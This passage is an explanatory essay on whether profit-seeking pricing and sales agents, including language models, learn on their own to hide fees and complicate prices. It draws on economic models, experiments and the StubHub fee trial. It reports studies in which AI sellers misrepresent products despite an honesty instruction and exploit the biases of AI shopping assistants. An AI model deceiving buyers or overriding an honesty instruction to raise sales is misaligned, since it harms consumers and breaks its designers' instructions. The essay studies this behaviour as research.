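# Do profit-seeking AI agents learn to obscure prices and terms without being told to?

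## What counts as obfuscation, and what counts as discovering it uninstructed?

In retail markets, obfuscation is any seller practice that makes the true price or terms of an offer harder to see, understand or act on. Ellison and Ellison (2009) used the word in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* to describe the practices of small retailers that sold computer parts through the price-comparison site Pricewatch. The site at first ranked sellers by item price alone, and some listed a memory module at $1 and then added a $40 "shipping and handling" fee at checkout.

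People devised those listings, but sellers now also use programs to set prices and language models to write listings and deal with customers. The owner may give such software no goal except profit or sales. If hiding a fee is profitable and the software can hide one, it might end up doing so without being told to. Whether that happens depends a good deal on what counts as obfuscation and what counts as the software having learned it on its own.

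### One rental car, four ways to obscure it

The UK's competition and consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), gives a car hire example of unlawful pricing in its price transparency guidance, *Unfair commercial practices* (2025). A website shows a car at £60 for 24 hours. The customer pays £60 online, then learns at the desk of a mandatory £40 "pick-up fee". The car is the base good, the product whose price the company advertises. The fee is an add-on, an extra charge that comes with the base good or after it. Showing a low first price and revealing mandatory charges later in the purchase is called drip pricing. The remedy is to display an all-in price, which includes every mandatory charge and here would be £100. The company mentioned the fee in its small print, but the CMA still treats the practice as unlawful because nobody can use a hire car without picking it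 up.

Other charges fall only on some renters. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warns renters that most companies want the tank full on return and otherwise charge their own price for fuel, which is usually higher than at a local petrol station. A company could print its fuel price beside the daily rate at almost no cost. Hiding an add-on charge that the seller could have disclosed this cheaply is called shrouding. Myopic consumers ignore the hidden charge when they choose a car, while sophisticated consumers expect it and can avoid it with some effort, in this case a detour to fill up. In Gabaix and Laibson's standard model of shrouding, set out in Sarver's (2024) lecture slides *Shrouded Attributes*, the practice can survive competition if enough buyers are myopic.

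Price complexity means stating all the terms in a form that makes the total hard to work out or compare. Car rental tolls are an example. According to the FTC, one company may charge a service fee for every day of the rental, including days without a toll road, usually up to a maximum. Another may charge a single fee that covers all tolls, and a third may add a fee to each toll. A renter who reads all the terms still cannot tell which is cheapest without guessing how many toll roads the trip will cross, and on how many days. The simplest version of price complexity, which the CMA calls partitioned pricing, lists the parts of a price without the total. In one of the CMA's examples, a booking site advertises five hotel nights for two people at £500. Below that it mentions a resort fee of £20 per person per night and a cleaning fee of £100, so the guests have to work out the £800 total themselves.

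A company also obfuscates when it makes cancelling hard to find or do, though a plainly stated cancellation fee is just a contract term. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulates a rental market with this kind of obfuscation. The contract includes a pre-ticked add-on bundle that bills automatically unless the renter cancels before a deadline given deep in a twenty-clause agreement. Sellers can also obstruct cancellation by requiring a phone call, a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep software out) or a confusing series of confirmation screens.

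Pre-ticked boxes and confirmation mazes are dark patterns, interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses five categories: obstruction, sneaking, interface interference, forced action and social engineering. The maze is obstruction, and the late pick-up fee is sneaking, which covers hiding or delaying information that would have changed the user's mind. Dark patterns only partly overlap with obfuscation. For example, a pop-up that repeatedly prompts visitors to accept cookies is a dark pattern but does not obscure a price.

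The breadth of the definition is partly a matter of choice. Ellison and Ellison, in *Search and Obfuscation in a Technologically Changing Retail Environment*, count any seller action that raises the customer's cost of searching for prices and product attributes. This includes the desk fee, the fuel price and the toll tariff. It fits the cancellation maze less well, because the renter encounters the maze after the search is over. The definition above includes the words "act on" to cover that case.

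None of this requires an intent to confuse the buyer, so it can apply to a program that may have no intentions. Lawmakers have taken a similar approach. A presentation published by the Dutch consumer authority, ACM (2023), quotes a Californian privacy law that covers interfaces which impair choice "regardless of a business's intent", and an EU text on online platforms that uses the phrase "either purposefully or in effect". The CMA's *Online Choice Architecture* (2022), a discussion paper on how website design influences buyers, also accepts that design can steer people "deliberately or unintentionally". But a test based only on effect could count tariffs that are complicated because the thing they price is complicated, such as road tolls that vary from trip to trip. An experiment on selling agents therefore needs to check whether the agent had a plainer way to present the same offer at about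 the same cost.

### High prices, personalised prices and price fixing

A company that advertises the same car at £150 a day, everything included, charges a high price without obscuring it. The US FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025) makes the same distinction. It requires sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to show the total price, but it doesn't ban any type of fee, restrict dynamic pricing, or limit how much sellers can charge.

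Personalised pricing is also distinct from obfuscation. If one renter sees £90 and another sees £110 for the same car, and both prices include all charges, each knows what the car will cost. The second renter may think this is unfair, but the company hasn't hidden what they will pay.

In price fixing, rival sellers keep their prices above the competitive level, either by agreement or through pricing algorithms that have learned not to undercut one another. Here too the buyer can see the price. The incentives also differ, according to Affonso (2026) in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*. Rivals who hold prices up must each resist the temptation to undercut. In Affonso's simulation, a platform and its sellers both exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants, and each gains from doing so, whatever the other does. Obfuscation often resembles the platform case, but Ellison and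 Ellison note that a firm may gain nothing by raising search costs on its own, even if all the firms in a market would like those costs to be higher. An experiment in which algorithms learn to charge high prices is therefore weak evidence that they would learn to hide them.

### Three kinds of agent

Whatever an agent learns, it can only act within its action space, the set of choices available to it. Within those limits, the agents researchers have studied change their behaviour in quite different ways.

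The simplest agents use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a numerical reward such as profit. A bandit is a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options and shifts towards those that have given the highest rewards. Suppose it can list the car either at "£100" or at "£60" with £40 to pay at the desk. It tries both and estimates the profit per visitor from each. If its estimate for one listing is £10 and the next visitor brings in £20, a learner that moves a tenth of the way towards each new result raises the estimate to £11. Over many visitors, it comes to favour the more profitable listing. Q-learning is similar but estimates the value of each action in each situation, for instance after each combination of rivals' last prices. That value includes both the immediate profit and the value of the situation the action leads to.

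These learners, such as the sellers in Affonso's simulation, start with no knowledge of cars, fees or people. In each of 20,000 rounds, a seller picks how heavily to manipulate its product description, from 0 to 3, and how much to bid for prominence, from 0 to 2. Affonso stresses that a seller can settle on a setting without understanding why it is profitable.

A language-model seller is a large language model that sets prices, writes listings or deals with customers on a seller's behalf. In many experiments it works under a profit mandate, an instruction to maximise profit that leaves open how. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of language models that compete on price, uses a typical one, which makes the model pricing manager of "Firm A" and adds, "Your goal is to maximize the firm's cumulative profit over the long run." The model's weights, the numbers that determine its output,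 stay fixed between rounds, but its prompt changes. Each round, the prompt contains a table of the last 20 rounds, with every firm's price and the model's own quantity and profit, together with a short plan and a short "insight" that the model wrote the round before. The model adapts only through this text, so deleting it would undo the adaptation.

The remaining kind is a language model whose weights developers train on sales. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a model reads a product description and writes two sales pitches, with some reasoning before each. Twenty simulated customers, played by another language model, choose the pitch they prefer. The researchers discard the losing pitch and adjust the weights to make text like the winning pitch and its reasoning more likely. In a variant, they also train the model to predict what the customers thought of the pitches. After training,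 the model applies what it learned to products it has never seen, with no table of past results in the prompt.

The types can mix. Huang and Xiao give each of their language-model sellers a conventional pricing tool that recommends a daily rate and fees.

### Degrees of "uninstructed"

A practice is uninstructed if the agent adopts it without a request from the designer, the prompt or the user, even if it was available as an action. This definition covers some very different findings, so it helps to sort them by how much the designers supplied.

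| Degree | What the designers supply | What the agent does with the rental car |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled choice | A menu on which one option is the obfuscating one | Picks "fee in the appendix" over "fee in the headline price" |
| Assembly | Neutral choices that obscure the price only in combination | Is free to create charges, name them and time them, and turns £100 into £60 now and £40 at the desk |
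| Against instruction | A profit or sales goal, plus a direction to be honest | Hides the £40 anyway |

Huang and Xiao's market gives sellers labelled options for whether to put each charge on the listing card, in a numbered clause or in an appendix, and whether to obstruct cancellation. An experiment like this can show whether, and under what conditions, an agent will choose obfuscation when it is offered, but not that the agent would have thought of it on its own.

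The label also matters more for some agents than for others. Affonso's paper uses the word "manipulation", but the Q-learner doesn't see it and can distinguish setting 3 from setting 0 only by what each earns. A language model that is shown the word "appendix" next to a fee can draw on a great deal of human writing about small print, so the same menu gives it a much bigger hint.

Assembly is harder to test, because the designers have to keep the action space wide without giving the answer away. A field called "fees revealed at checkout" would turn the experiment back into a labelled choice. If the space is too narrow, though, agents have no way to obfuscate. The pricing managers in *Who Leads and Who Collects* submitted a single price each round, so they could keep prices high together but had no fee to hide. El and Zou's model writes its pitches in free text, which is about as wide as an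 action space gets.

El and Zou also instructed their models to stay truthful, but misrepresentation in the sales pitches still rose with training. The result therefore belongs in the last row of the table, with the reservation that they measured false claims about products, which are closely related to hidden fees but not the same. In their example, the trained model describes a watch case as silicone, although the product description does not mention the material.

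The rows are not strictly ranked. An agent could disobey an instruction to be honest by choosing the worst item on a labelled menu, without inventing anything. Interpreting an experiment therefore requires knowing both what the agent could do and what its designers told it.

### Recalling a practice and finding it through reward

If a Q-learner settles on the desk fee, it learned to do so from reward, because it started with only its menu of options. By contrast, a language model's training text very probably includes car-hire contracts, travellers' complaints about them, and regulators' lists of forbidden practices with worked examples. The model may write a pick-up fee into its first listing, before it has any sales figures. That behaviour is uninstructed, but it is closer to copying human practice than to discovery.

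If an agent obscures prices because it recalls the practice, it should do so from the first round, in the settings where human sellers do, and may continue even in a market where this loses money. A practice that comes from reward should build up with experience and fade when it stops being profitable. It could also take forms that no human seller has tried, for instance against AI shopping assistants, whose weaknesses differ from people's. Making hidden fees unprofitable removes the cause if they come from reward, but may do little if the model writes them out of habit.

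El and Zou's figures illustrate how the two combine. A checker model flagged misrepresentation in 0.91% of Qwen's pitches and 2.28% of Llama's before either model was trained on sales, so the simulated customers cannot have caused it. After training on winning pitches, the shares were 1.43% and 2.41%. The increase, small in Llama's case, can be attributed to the pursuit of sales. Even that increase is not purely discovery, because the method reinforces only pitches that the model has already written. The model invented the details, and the customers' choices made them more common.

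## When does hiding part of the price pay in a competitive market?

A seller can learn from profit to hide a fee only if hiding it earns more than showing it, which seems doubtful in a competitive market. A renter who finds no fuel price on a hire company's website can guess that the price is high, because a company with cheap fuel would advertise it. If every renter reasoned this way, the company with the cheapest fuel would publish its price, then the next cheapest, until only the most expensive had not. Rivals also have a motive to tell buyers the full cost. The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that a manufacturer could win customers by telling them what they would pay in total and keeping its own extras cheap.

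Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, showed that these pressures can fail if some buyers do not think about the extras when they choose. Such buyers seem to be common. In one survey they cite, only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine. In a UK Treasury survey, half of respondents had no information about what their own bank charged for common services.

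### The Gabaix-Laibson model

The car hire company's fuel charge fits the model well because a renter can avoid it by filling the tank before returning the car. The model needs four quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of buyers who are myopic | 0.6 |
| p̄ | The most a company can charge for the add-on | £20 |
| e | What it costs a buyer, in money or trouble, to avoid the add-on | £8 |
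| μ | A company's average total profit per customer | £3 |

The cap p̄ exists because customers will refuse a high enough charge, complain or find a last-minute way to avoid it, and because the law may limit fees. Competition determines μ, the combined margin on the base good and the add-on. In this example, the margin on the base good alone is negative. Let D(x) be the share of buyers who choose a company when its offer looks better than its rivals' by x. Then μ = D(0)/D′(0), which is small when a slight price cut attracts many buyers and zero under perfect competition.

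Each company first sets a base price p and an add-on price p̂, and decides whether to shroud the add-on price or publish it for free. Buyers then choose a company. Those who expect an expensive add-on can take steps to avoid it, and everyone else pays for it later. If any company publishes its add-on price, a fraction λ of the myopic buyers notice and then behave like sophisticated buyers towards every company.

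If all the companies shroud, nobody can see p̂ when choosing a car. Lowering it would attract no extra customers, so each company charges the full £20. Sophisticated renters expect this price and spend £8 to avoid the add-on, so only the myopic 60% pay for it. The add-on therefore brings in αp̄, or £12 per customer on average.

Companies compete for this £12 through the base price. To keep the sums short, let the car and the fuel cost the company nothing. Each customer is then worth p + αp̄, and a company whose rivals charge p\* chooses p to maximise

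(p + αp̄) × D(p\* − p).

At the best choice, a slightly higher price gains as much from the remaining customers as it loses from those who leave. This gives D(p\* − p) = (p + αp̄) × D′(p\* − p). In a symmetric equilibrium p equals p\*, so p + αp̄ = D(0)/D′(0) = μ, and the base price is

p = −αp̄ + μ = −12 + 3 = −£9.

A negative price means a price below cost. If the car cost £50 a day to supply, the company would advertise it at £41. Relative to cost, myopic renters pay −£9 + £20 = £11. Sophisticated renters pay −£9 and spend effort worth £8, so their total is −£1.

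A rival might now try Shapiro's strategy by charging everyone a transparent £3, which earns it the same £3 per customer as before, and warning renters about the other companies' fuel charge. Myopic renters who miss the warning compare £3 with −£9 and go to the shrouding companies. Renters who hear it learn to avoid the £20 charge. They can pay the rival £3 or stay with a shrouding company for −£1, including the cost of the trip to the petrol station. To match that, the rival would have to lose £1 on every customer. Some renters may still prefer the rival for its location or other reasons, but it has fewer customers than when it shrouded and earns no more from each. Gabaix and Laibson use the term "curse of debiasing" for this problem, in which educating buyers helps them but not the company that educates them.

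The same reasoning gives the general condition. For a given base price, a company that publishes can charge e for the add-on, the most that informed buyers will pay rather than avoid it, and collect e from everybody. Or it can keep charging p̄ and collect only from the myopic buyers who failed to notice, which brings in (1 − λ)αp̄. A company that shrouds collects αp̄. That is always more than (1 − λ)αp̄, and it is more than e whenever

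α > e/p̄.

In the example, the threshold is 8/20 = 0.4, and shrouding is an equilibrium because 60% of renters are myopic. A company loses £9 on each sophisticated customer but cannot get rid of them, because they look the same as everyone else at the time of sale and a higher base price would drive away the profitable customers too.

### Who ends up with the money

The companies do not gain from hiding their add-on prices. If all of them published those prices, they would charge −£5 for the car and £8 for the fuel, and would still earn £3 per customer.

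| | All companies shroud | All companies publish |
|---|---|---|
| Base price | −£9 | −£5 |
| Add-on price | £20 | £8 |
| Cost to a myopic buyer | £11 | £3 |
| Cost to a sophisticated buyer, including effort | −£1 | £3 |
| Profit per customer | £3 | £3 |

While its rivals shroud, each company earns more by shrouding than by publishing, but competition passes the proceeds on through lower base prices. Sophisticated renters receive part of the money that myopic renters lose. The rest is wasted, because 40% of renters each go to £8 worth of effort to avoid buying fuel that costs the company nothing to supply, an average loss of £3.20 per renter. Sarver points out that educating a few renters increases this loss. If the myopic share falls from 60% to 50%, more renters make the detour and the average loss rises to £4. The loss disappears only if the myopic share drops below 40% and the companies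 start to publish.

Mandatory charges, such as the £40 pick-up fee at the hire desk, work differently because buyers cannot avoid them even if they foresee them. Gabaix and Laibson mention this case in a footnote. Everyone pays the full p̄, so with a £20 cap the base price drops to −20 + 3 = −£17 and all renters pay £3 in total. If any buyers are unsophisticated, shrouding is then the only equilibrium. Such drip pricing transfers nothing between buyers in the model, but the model assumes that everyone buys. In practice a low first price draws in people who would not have bought if they had known the total. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a $50 printer whose owner prints ten pages a day at 10 cents a page, which comes to $1,460 over four years. A manufacturer that advertised this figure might lose the sale, which gives it another reason to leave it out.

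### When shrouding breaks down

Shrouding stops being an equilibrium if there are too few myopic buyers, if the cap on the add-on price is low, or if avoiding the add-on is possible but costly. Suppose only 30% of renters in the example are myopic. Shrouding companies can then afford a base price of only −£3, and a sophisticated renter pays −3 + 8 = £5 in total. A rival that charges −£4 for the car and openly charges £8 for the fuel costs informed renters £4. It also looks cheaper to renters who see only the base price. It attracts more customers and earns £4 from each, instead of £3.

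In the model, a low e protects hidden charges, which may seem backwards. An informed buyer who can avoid the charge cheaply has more reason to stay with the company that levies it. With the original 60% of myopic renters, raising e from £8 to £13 would lift the threshold to 0.65 and end the shrouding equilibrium.

Even where shrouding is an equilibrium, publishing prices can be one too. Suppose 60% of renters are myopic again, but all the companies already publish their fuel prices and half of the myopic renters have noticed. If one company stops publishing, renters still know about fuel charges from its rivals' advertisements. If it also raises its fuel price to £20, only the 30% of renters who remain unaware will pay, which brings in £6 per customer instead of £8, so it keeps the price at £8. Both equilibria exist when α > e/p̄ > (1 − λ)α, which in this example means that more than a third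 of the myopic renters must notice a published price. Two markets with the same buyers and costs can therefore settle on opposite practices, depending on what each seller expects the others to do. An experiment may also reach a different outcome if all its sellers start with hidden fees rather than open prices.

Buyers may also learn from experience. In an extension of the model, companies fix their prices once and buyers face the add-on several times. If renters face the fuel charge on two trips, and myopic ones pay it on the first and avoid it on the second, the threshold doubles to 0.8, so a 60% myopic share no longer meets it. Bank customers pay fewer add-on fees the longer they have held their accounts, which is some evidence of such learning. But Gabaix and Laibson note that inexperienced customers keep arriving, people forget, and companies invent new charges. Shrouding also becomes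 easier to sustain if publishing costs money, or if a company that admits to its own fuel charge makes renters suspicious only of that company.

The model treats the share of myopic buyers as fixed. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, 2026) makes it depend on what sellers do. Buyers misjudge their own future behaviour, for example by expecting to repay a loan early, but can correct the mistake by studying the contract closely. They do so when the loss they would avoid outweighs the effort. A monopolist therefore holds back, because a harsher contract earns more from each naive customer but leaves fewer of them. Competing firms can't hold back, because a firm that softened its hidden terms would have to make its contract less attractive to naive buyers to break even, and would lose them to a rival. Competition can therefore produce harsher contracts than monopoly.

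Sellers can profit from delaying when they reveal a price even if no buyers are naive. *Search and Competition with Flexible Investigations* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2021) models shoppers who visit sellers one at a time and must spend effort to examine each product. These shoppers always prefer to see the price before they start examining. Sellers prefer to reveal it afterwards only if the product's expected quality and the effort needed to examine it are both high enough. Otherwise, sellers also do better when prices are visible from the start.

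### When sellers keep some of the gain

In the Gabaix-Laibson model, hidden charges do not raise industry profits because firms can cut base prices without limit. In real markets, there is often a floor below which firms can't cut prices. For example, a bank that paid people £100 to open an account would attract many who took the money and never used the account. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) studies markets where the visible price has such a floor and naive buyers ignore an additional charge unless a firm reveals it.

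Take a product that costs £10 to supply. Firms cannot sell it for less than £5 up front, and they add a hidden £20, so each sale earns £15. If there are N equal firms, each earns 15/N per buyer in the market. Now let the product be worth £13 to buyers. A firm that reveals the £20 charge makes everyone see that rivals are asking £25 for something worth £13. It can then sell to the whole market for just under £13 and earn about £3 per buyer. Deception is stable if 15/N is at least 3, so it survives with five firms and collapses with six. In general, for a visible floor price f, a hidden charge a, a cost c and a value to buyers v that is below f + a, it survives if

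(f + a − c)/N ≥ v − c.

If the product is worth only £8, which is less than it costs to make, the right-hand side is negative. No firm can earn anything by being honest, so deception persists with any number of firms. Heidhues and colleagues therefore reach the odd conclusion that bad products are more reliably profitable than good ones. A better alternative on the market can leave firms selling the inferior product with even less to gain from honesty, because it draws away the sophisticated buyers and makes the inferior product wasteful by comparison.

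Information about individual customers can also let sellers keep the money they make from hidden fees. *Dynamic Competition in Deceptive Markets* (Johnen, 2019) extends the model to two periods. In the first, companies know only how many buyers are naive. By the second, each company has seen which of its own customers paid the hidden fee, so it can offer different prices to those who paid it and those who didn't.

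Suppose again that the hidden fee is £20 and that 60% of customers are naive. A rival that attracted a typical mix of customers would earn an average of £12 each in hidden fees, so it could price the service up to £12 below cost without losing money. But the customers' current company knows which of them are naive, and it offers only those customers a discount large enough to keep them. The rival then attracts mainly sophisticated customers, who never pay the fee, and loses up to £12 on each. Rivals therefore compete less hard, and the informed company keeps part of the £20. In Johnen's comparison cases, profits fall to zero if companies have no data on which customers are naive, or if all buyers understand the fees and can see them.

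Johnen also finds that companies compete less in the first period, before they have any private data. A company without customers would have nothing to lose by revealing everyone's hidden fees, so its rivals are safer leaving it a share of the market.

### Complicated prices

A seller can also publish every charge and rely on buyers to add them up wrong. Carlin (2009), in *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets*, models firms that sell an identical product and choose both a price and how complicated to make it. Expert buyers work out all the prices and choose the cheapest. The others give up and pick a firm at random. When a firm complicates its prices, more buyers give up, and they may then go to any firm in the market.

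Firms can't all settle on one price here. If they all charged the same price above cost, one could undercut the rest slightly and win all the experts. If they all charged cost, one could raise its price and still profit from the confused buyers. In equilibrium, each firm draws its price at random from a range, and its best level of complexity depends on that price. An expert buys from the firm only if it is the cheapest, while a confused buyer has a 1/N chance of buying from it, where N is the number of firms. Confusing an expert therefore helps the firm when its chance of being the cheapest is below 1/N, so only firms with high prices make their prices complex.

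With two firms, this means each firm chooses complexity half the time. With six, it does so with probability (1/6)^(1/5), or about 70%, and with ten, about 77%. With more competitors, each firm is less likely to be the cheapest, so more firms have a reason to confuse buyers. Prices can even rise as firms enter the market.

Differences between tariffs can confuse buyers even when each tariff is simple. In *Price Competition with Consumer Confusion* (Chioveanu and Zhou, 2009), firms choose how to present a price, and buyers may be unable to compare two offers because their formats differ. The car rental tolls are an example, since each company's tariff is easy to understand on its own. In this model too, additional firms can raise the industry's profits and harm buyers.

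### Experiments with human sellers

Carlin's result and the equation from Heidhues and colleagues imply different answers about whether more competitors help, while in the Gabaix-Laibson model the number of firms does not affect the threshold. Normann and Wenzel (2019), in *Shrouding add-on information*, tested the question in a Düsseldorf laboratory with 182 people, who played sellers in markets of two or four for 15 rounds. In each round they set a base price from 0 to 10 and chose action A or action B, which stood for shrouding. A computer always bought from the cheapest seller. If all sellers chose B, the one with the lowest price earned an extra 10 on each unit sold. A seller who chose A earned an extra 5 per unit, and anyone who chose B while another seller chose A earned nothing extra.

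| Sellers in the market | Opponents | How often sellers chose to shroud | Markets in which all did | Average selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Change each round | 73% | 56% | 2.48 |
| Four | Change each round | 15% | 0% | 0.14 |
| Two | Stay the same | 73% | 62% | 4.36 |
| Four | Stay the same | 29% | 7% | 0.79 |

With either two or four sellers, this game has an equilibrium in which every seller shrouds and another in which every seller discloses. But shrouding is riskier with four. If we ignore prices and each other seller shrouds with probability s, a seller in a pair expects 10s from shrouding and 5 from disclosing, so shrouding is better when s is above 50%. In a group of four, a seller expects 10s³ from shrouding, so s has to be above 79%.

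Among pairs of sellers who stayed together, the base price was also higher when they could choose whether to shroud. Their average selling price was 4.36, compared with 1.46 for pairs who could set only prices. Normann and Wenzel attribute the difference to punishment. A seller who was undercut could respond by disclosing, and then neither seller could earn the extra 10 per unit. When other pairs had only the shrouding decision, all of them shrouded in every round.

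The neutral labels make this experiment a useful comparison for reinforcement learners. Participants saw two letters and their payoffs, so they could not draw on what they knew about hidden fees or refuse to deceive someone. Like a Q-learner, they had to go by what each action earned. The experiment cannot show that hiding a fee is profitable against real buyers, because the designers built the profit into the rules. They also set a price floor of zero, which made shrouding twice as profitable for the group as disclosure, an advantage shrouding does not have in the Gabaix-Laibson model.

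Four competitors may not be enough to keep prices open. Normann and Wenzel themselves mention telephone services for which many companies offered confusing tariffs, and suggest that tougher competition led the companies to invent new things to hide. They also cite an experiment by Kalayci (2016) in which the number of sellers did not affect how many attributes each gave its product to confuse buyers. One honest seller was enough to end shrouding in the Düsseldorf game, but a seller in a market like Carlin's can complicate its own price even if its rivals don't.

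Fehr and Wu (2021), in *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets*, used human buyers and gave sellers more freedom. Six sellers and ten buyers traded imaginary phones for 20 periods. Each phone had a visible base price and up to six extra features, each with its own value and price. Buyers had to buy all the features with the phone, and could see them only by clicking through them one at a time, paying a small amount for every second spent. Sellers chose the number of features, their total value and their total price. A computer then divided the totals among the features at random, and sellers could ask for a new division as often as they liked.

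In Fehr and Wu's experimental markets where phone features had real value, sellers kept about a third of the gains from trade, even after prices had settled. In about 40% of cases, buyers looked at the features of one phone or none. Sellers made their phones more complicated than necessary and listed the best features at the top, where buyers would see them, and the worst at the bottom. Base prices fell below cost over the first ten periods, much as in Gabaix and Laibson's theory, and sellers made their profit on the features. Feature prices did not rise to the maximum, however, because some buyers compared them. When Fehr and Wu instead showed buyers the total net value of each phone, prices fell to cost within a few periods, so the original profits must have come from the obscurity.

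The sellers came closer to assembling this tactic themselves than to choosing it from a menu. No option on their screens was labelled "hide the bad features", and they worked out the order of the list on their own. But they were adults who had shopped for phones and flights before, so some of them may have been imitating what they had seen.

Fehr and Wu ran more markets in which the extra features added no value and only split the price into more parts. Obfuscation was much less stable in these markets than when features had value. It stayed high in half of them, and sellers took a share of the gains similar to that in the other treatment. In the rest, it declined until buyers received nearly all the gains. Buyers in those markets had noticed that a longer list of features usually meant a worse deal, and they avoided complicated phones even when the price and value were as good as those of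 a simple one. Where features had value, a longer list usually meant a better phone, and buyers never learned to avoid complicated ones.

Evidence for Carlin's specific prediction also depends on who is buying. In *Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets*, sellers of an identical good chose a price and split it into a tariff of one, two or three parts. With simulated buyers that behaved as Carlin assumes, sellers with high prices chose complicated tariffs more often than sellers with low prices. The pattern was weaker with human buyers.

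## What would a learning agent need in order to find it by trial and error?

The human sellers in these experiments could think about what a buyer might overlook. A bandit has only a set of options and a record of what each has earned, so it will learn to hide a fee only if hiding it is one of the options and the bandit tries that option often enough to measure the result. Buyers must also spend more when they see the fee late, and any later costs, such as refunds, must either be smaller than the gain or be left out of the reward.

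### An online shop with two displays

Suppose a shop's software picks one of two displays for each visitor. The all-in display shows the full price from the start, and the drip display adds a mandatory charge at checkout. The total is the same, and the shop makes $20 profit on every order. If 4.0% of visitors buy from the all-in display and 4.5% from the drip display, the profit per visitor is

all-in: 0.040 × $20 = $0.80

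drip: 0.045 × $20 = $0.90.

A bandit that learns these two values will favour the drip display.

The ten-cent gap is hard to measure because more than 95% of visitors buy nothing from either display. After 1,000 visitors to each, the shop should expect 45 drip orders and 40 all-in orders, but there is still more than a one-in-four chance that the all-in display is ahead. A statistician might ask for an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if no gap exists. The number of visitors this takes, for each display, is about

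(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.040 × 0.960 + 0.045 × 0.955) / 0.005² ≈ 25,500.

A bandit faces the same noise, although it runs no such test. If it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, the estimate will typically be off by about $0.90, or nine times the gap, and the bandit will keep switching between the displays. If it averages all its results instead, it has about a 1 in 400 chance of ranking the displays wrongly after 25,500 visitors to each.

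### Which options the agent has

If the software has no built-in drip-pricing display, the agent needs controls it can combine to create one. Suppose it controls an advertised price, which starts at $100, and a checkout charge, which starts at zero. If it cuts the advertised price first, it earns less on each order and will probably undo the change unless sales rise a lot. If it first adds a small checkout charge that buyers barely react to, profit rises at once, and it can later lower the advertised price and raise the charge. An agent that adjusts one setting at a time can reach drip pricing this way, but it may have to make the changes in the right order.

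Giving the agent more options also leaves fewer visitors to test each one. Five fee sizes, four points at which to reveal the fee and three names for it make 60 possible displays. Showing each display to 25,500 visitors would take about 1.5 million visitors. An agent that drops poor options early needs fewer, but a small shop may still have too few visitors for its agent to find the best way to hide a fee.

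### Whether the agent tries them

Even with only two displays, a learner can miss the better one. In 1974, the economist Michael Rothschild described pricing under uncertain demand as a two-armed bandit problem. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, he saw that a seller who always charges the price that currently looks best can get stuck on a worse one forever, because the seller learns nothing about the alternative. In the shop, there is about a one-in-six chance that the first 100 visitors to the drip display place two orders or fewer. The learner would then value that display at $0.40 or less. If it values the all-in display at about $0.80, it will switch to that one and never correct the mistake.

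The usual remedy is to choose at random some of the time. If the software does this for 10% of visitors, 5% of all visitors get the display it currently ranks lower. Showing that display to the required 25,500 visitors then takes 510,000 visitors in total, or about 17 months at 1,000 a day. The experiment is cheap, since each visitor who gets the worse display costs the shop an average of ten cents, or $2,550 for all 25,500.

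A language-model seller can explore without a rule that makes it try random actions. In a test reported in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a DeepSeek model set prices as a monopolist for 300 periods without knowing the demand function. It began with prices between $1.33 and $1.50, briefly tried prices as high as $5.00, and by period 224 had settled at $1.82, within 1% of the most profitable price. Its reasoning mentioned testing what buyers would pay, but also the textbook rule of equating marginal revenue and marginal cost, so it may have relied partly on prior knowledge. The model could set only a price, so the test did not cover hidden fees.

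A learner doesn't always need to observe its reward. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) considers opponents with predictable biases, including one who always plays the move that would have beaten your last one. Against this opponent in rock-paper-scissors, a player who doesn't know the rules can try all three moves, note the reply to each, and win every round from the fifth onwards without ever learning who won. The result shows that an agent may need to know very little about a bias to exploit it, although shoppers are far less predictable than this opponent.

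### How buyers respond: the StubHub experiment

The ticket resale site StubHub ran an experiment that measured the signal such a learner would receive. The site had shown prices with all fees included since January 2014. Between 19 and 31 August 2015, it randomly assigned half of its US visitors to a version that showed only the ticket price until checkout, where it added a fee of about 15% plus any shipping charge. The other half still saw the full price from the start, with a notice saying that it included everything. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed data from several million users in *Price Salience and Product Choice*.

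| Outcome | Change when fees appeared only at checkout |
|---|---|
| Revenue per user over the whole experiment | +20.6% |
| Share of users who bought at least once | +14.1% |
| Chance of a purchase in a single visit | +12.4% |
| Spending per buyer | +5.4% |

The rise in purchases per visit almost matches the 12.5% increase in the shop example, from 4.0% to 4.5%. Revenue rose more than purchases did because showing the fee late also led people to choose more expensive seats. An agent rewarded for revenue would therefore have had a larger difference to detect than one rewarded for orders. A site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day could also detect the difference quickly. If StubHub's conversion rate were similar to the shop's, it would have had enough visitors within hours.

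An earlier StubHub experiment in 2012 gave similar results. The site included fees in the listed prices for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches and added them at checkout for the rest. Visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets when the listed prices included fees, although with so few matches the result fell just short of the usual 5% significance level.

People designed these tests. StubHub's staff built both versions of the page, set the fees, decided what to measure and, on 1 September 2015, switched the whole site to showing fees late in the purchase. A bandit algorithm given the same two pages would probably have made the same choice.

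The reward also has to measure the right thing. In the 2015 experiment, users who saw fees late were 19% more likely to select a ticket but 45% less likely to complete the purchase once they reached the checkout page. They still bought more overall, so many more of them must have reached that page. By contrast, Blake and colleagues describe a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema that revealed its surcharge for 3D films only at checkout, where more people started a purchase but more dropped out, and the two effects cancelled out. An agent rewarded for completed sales would have gained nothing by hiding that surcharge, while one rewarded for started purchases would have learned to hide it even though the cinema earned nothing extra.

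### Costs that arrive after checkout

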